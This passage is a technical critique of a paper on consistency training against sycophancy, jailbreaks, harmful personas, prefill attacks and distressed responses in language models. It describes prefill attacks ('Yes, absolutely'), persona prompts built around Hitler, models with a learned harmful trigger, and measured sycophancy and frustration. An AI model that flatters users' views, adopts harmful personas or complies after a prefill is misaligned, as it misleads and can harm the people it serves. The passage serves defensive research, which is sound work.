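The ablation can't show how to scale penalties across layers of unequal width, because every MLP block in Gemma-3-4B has the same number of hidden units. Dividing by d or by √d would multiply all the layers' penalties by one constant, so the choice between them, which mattered so much in the three-layer example, would not change the layers' relative weights here.

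Gautam and colleagues take the small advantage of penalising all layers as confirmation that sycophancy involves the whole network. Other studies find it more concentrated. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, steered it most effectively through a few attention heads in the middle layers. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, traces it to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven open models. The ablation itself is compatible with these findings because it measures where a penalty gives a useful training signal, and a penalty placed after the responsible layer can still correct that layer.

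### Jensen-Shannon divergence on attention

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p‖q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose a head divides its attention 0.6 and 0.4 between two words of the clean prompt. On the wrapped prompt, it gives them 0.3 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the user's opinion. If we treat the opinion as a position with zero attention on the clean prompt, the distributions are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). KL(wrapped ‖ clean) is infinite because the clean distribution assigns zero to a position that receives half the attention on the wrapped prompt. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.22.

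Because Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, its gradient fades when the two distributions barely overlap. For example, a head might attend only to the question on the clean prompt. If the wrapper draws half of the head's attention, the gradient on the question's attention score (the number that goes into the softmax) has size 0.14. If the wrapper draws 99.9%, the gradient is about 40 times smaller, at 0.003, even though the head needs more correction. KL divergence with the clean distribution as its first argument would give gradients of size 0.5 and 0.999 in these two cases.

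Gautam and colleagues chose Jensen-Shannon divergence after comparing seven losses over 5,000 training steps. These included squared differences between attention weights, squared distance between attention outputs, an entropy penalty and several combinations. The squared losses on attention weights were in the hundreds, while the Jensen-Shannon losses stayed near 0.01 and were similar in all layers. The loss on attention outputs was the least stable and grew exponentially in the later layers.

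These curves are weak evidence about which loss is best. They show the size and smoothness of each loss, but the paper doesn't report how much bias each one removed. The scale also depends on the implementation. The squared distance between two attention distributions can't exceed 2, so a value in the hundreds must come from summing over many tokens or heads, or from a multiplier. Averaging would have made the values similar in scale to Jensen-Shannon divergence.

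For AttCT itself, there are bias figures for different layers and weightings. The last column covers questions about politics and philosophy in which users describe their own views, and a model that ignored those views would score 50%:

| Penalised layers and weights | Bias on MMLU | Bias on separate questions | Agreement with user's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, equal weights | 0.005 | 0.0231 | 76.6% |
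| All layers, "linear decay" | 0.022 | 0.0210 | 75.8% |
| All layers, "exponential decay" | 0.022 | 0.0189 | 75.9% |
| Last half | 0.010 | 0.0231 | 73.4% |
| Last quarter | below 0.001 | 0.0210 | 71.4% |

The initial MMLU bias was 0.517, so every version removed at least 95% of it. Using the last quarter of the layers worked best on MMLU, but only by about five answers in 1,000, and it beat using all layers by two answers in 951 on the separate questions. The 5.2-point drop in agreement is the best sign that late layers help, since it is too large to be sampling error alone. But the smooth schedules that favour late layers did slightly worse than equal weights on MMLU.

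Other changes also gave no clear improvement over the default. Training all four projections lowered bias on the separate questions to 0.0137 but raised it to 0.026 on MMLU, and quadrupling the size of the LoRA matrices made little difference. Mixing in a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original outputs on ordinary text weakened the debiasing, and at the higher of two mixing ratios the reduction in MMLU bias fell from 99% to 56%. Gautam and colleagues had added the penalty because early models became incoherent, but they later traced the incoherence to an unrelated bug.

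### Results by threat

The comparison also includes ACT and BCT, which trains on the model's own clean answers. The sycophancy and jailbreak rows average five models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The other rows each use one 27-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| Threat and measure | Before | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy on MMLU: share of bias left | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
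| Sycophancy on separate questions: share of bias left | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Jailbreaks: successful attacks on ClearHarm | 35% | 36% | not tested | 37% | 27% |
| Harmful personas: identity adopted | 93% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Benign personas: alignment score out of 100 | 90 | 100 | 96 | 60 | 98 |
| Prefilled responses: added compliance, in points | 36 | 0 | 80 | 0 (with BCT) | 36 |
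| Repeated rejection: frustration from 0 to 10 | 4.50 | 0.54 | 5.31 | 5.87 | 6.11 |

ACT removed more bias than MLPCT on all five models with the separate questions, and on four of five with MMLU. ACT uses squared distance on the residual stream, while MLPCT uses cosine distance on MLP states. Cosine distance had worked better than squared distance when both were applied to MLP states, but these results don't support a general rule that cosine is the better distance for transformers. The methods also differed in learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶ for ACT and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for MLPCT in the published settings).

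The BCT results need caution because they differ from earlier findings. Irpan and colleagues had found BCT about as good as ACT against sycophancy and much better against jailbreaks, including on two of the same Gemma models. Here, BCT left 95% of the MMLU bias and stopped no additional jailbreaks. All the methods used small LoRA matrices and short training runs, which may not have been enough for BCT.

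AttCT's effect on jailbreaks varied by model. It cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 51% to 23% on Gemma-3-4B, but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything. A summary in the paper also lists jailbreak figures for ACT, but they equal BCT's on all three tests, and according to a table caption, ACT was not evaluated on jailbreaks.

Each prompt in the persona test lists up to 32 harmless biographical facts about someone, such as Hitler, followed by questions about who the model is and what it would do with power. Training used facts about Hitler only, while the test covered 44 real and fictional figures. MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any of these personas. But the model's alignment score was exactly 60 for all 20 benign figures, compared with an average of 90 before training. The identical scores suggest that its answers barely depended on the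 facts in the prompt anymore, a mild form of the constant output that consistency penalties can produce.

Gautam and colleagues tested only BCT on models with a learned trigger. These models had been trained on harmful advice with a system prompt that described the bad behaviour, and they misbehaved mainly when that prompt was present. With the prompt restored, they gave misaligned answers on the main dataset 29% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. Training each model with BCT on at most 200 of its own trigger-free responses reduced this rate to nearly zero.

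### Prefilled responses give no signal

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's response, for example "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. The wrapped prompt is then the clean prompt with extra text at the end.

Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the prefill doesn't affect earlier positions. Every shared position has the same activations and attention weights on both inputs. The positions that the prefill does change, its own and later ones, have no clean counterpart. When training starts from the original model, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT therefore all have zero loss and no gradient, whatever the distance or the layer weights.

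BCT can act at those positions. This version uses the original model's probabilities for the first word of a response to the clean prompt as the target at every position along the prefill. If the clean response would begin with a refusal, the model learns to break off and refuse at any point. This reduced the added compliance to zero on both models tested. The training also included a small loss on ordinary refusals, so the consistency term may not account for the entire reduction.

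ACT's result on Gemma-3-27B is puzzling. A loss of zero should leave the model unchanged, yet the added compliance rose from 36 to 80 points. Rounding may be one cause, since two computations of the same large activations can differ slightly, and Adam can turn the tiny gradients into full-sized steps. On Llama 3.1 8B, ACT barely changed the attack's success but lowered MMLU accuracy from 59.4% to 50.6%, which would also be consistent with updates driven by noise.

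Activation training can still protect against inserted text if the training pairs differ before the response begins. Shah and colleagues trained their ACT models on such pairs, and the models refused even after an inserted chain of thought that favoured complying.

Gautam and colleagues also report that MLPCT training against sycophancy carried over to prefill attacks, reducing added compliance on Gemma-3-27B from 52 points to 34. But in their detailed results, 52 is the starting figure for Llama and Gemma's is 36, so the improvement on Gemma is only two points.

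### Repeated rejection

Activation penalties made Gemma-3-27B's responses more frustrated in a test where the user rejects every answer, for up to 20 turns, with neutral messages such as "I don't think that's right, try again". The model's responses grow increasingly distressed in such conversations even before training. A second model scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10. On everyday requests, 62.4% of the responses at turn 20 scored at least 5 before training. This share rose to 89.6% after ACT, 88.8% after MLPCT and 84.8% after AttCT, and fell to zero after BCT.

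Some of this harm isn't specific to consistency training, since ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions also raised the figure, to 78.4%. On maths puzzles, however, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average frustration from 4.50 to 3.20, while all three activation penalties raised it.

In a related test, the model could issue a command to shut itself down. The paper describes the activation methods as matching or exceeding the original rate, but most of the rates it reports are lower. After MLPCT, for example, the rate dropped from 42% to 32% on everyday requests and from 47% to 36% on puzzles.

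Gautam and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The loss covered the question, the model's latest answer and the user's rejection, typically about 612 tokens, but the clean prompt contained only the question. Most of the compared positions had no real counterpart, so matching them didn't define a calm response. The penalties also treated every coordinate alike, although earlier work had linked desperation and calm to a few directions in the residual stream. BCT avoided both problems by training directly on calm answers. The MLP version in this test penalised the residual stream after each MLP block instead of the hidden units, so it wasn't quite the method from the ablation.

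As a side effect, BCT's training on calm answers raised the share of ClearHarm attacks that the model refused from 49% to 87%, according to the paper's appendix and Neil Shah's *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*. The paper's table of effects across threats wrongly lists these figures as the share of attacks that succeeded, so the improvement appears as a harm. The activation methods lowered the refusal rate to between 34% and 39%.

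### A shared pathway through the residual stream

The three activation penalties, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT, tended to succeed and fail together, and they changed the model in similar ways. Training Gemma-3-4B with any one of them lowered the other two losses, whereas BCT mainly lowered its own. For each trained model, Gautam and colleagues measured how far activations had shifted from the original model at the last token of each prompt, and averaged the shift over 300 sycophancy prompts. At layer 13, the cosines between the three penalties' shifts averaged about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. Cosines between random vectors of width 2,560 would have a standard deviation of 0.02. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a clearly different shift, so dominant units alone probably don't explain the similarity. The cosine between BCT's shift and the other three was near zero at layer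 13 and negative deeper in the network.

This agreement follows partly from the design. If a wrapped prompt produces the same residual stream as the clean prompt in every layer, the MLP states and the attention among shared tokens also match. All three methods also work by changing attention projections.

Gautam and colleagues also added each method's shift to the original model, then removed its effect on the residual stream at one later layer. This eliminated nearly all of the change in the answers, for BCT as well as the activation methods. They conclude that the residual stream carries the correction, but the architecture almost guarantees this result, because later layers receive the earlier layers' output only through that stream. Once the stream is back to its original state, the model gives its original answer.

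Patching is more informative because it shows how late in the network changing one activation can still correct an answer. Copying a single activation from the ACT-trained model into the original model at layer 26 corrected 78% of the answers that training had fixed. Patches in early layers did little, and so did patches from the BCT model.

If the activation penalties make much the same correction, combining them should add little. Gautam and colleagues tested this on three models by pairing each model's two best methods, alternating between them or applying one after the other. The best combination roughly matched the better single method on the main bias tests, and gains on one measure often came with losses on another.
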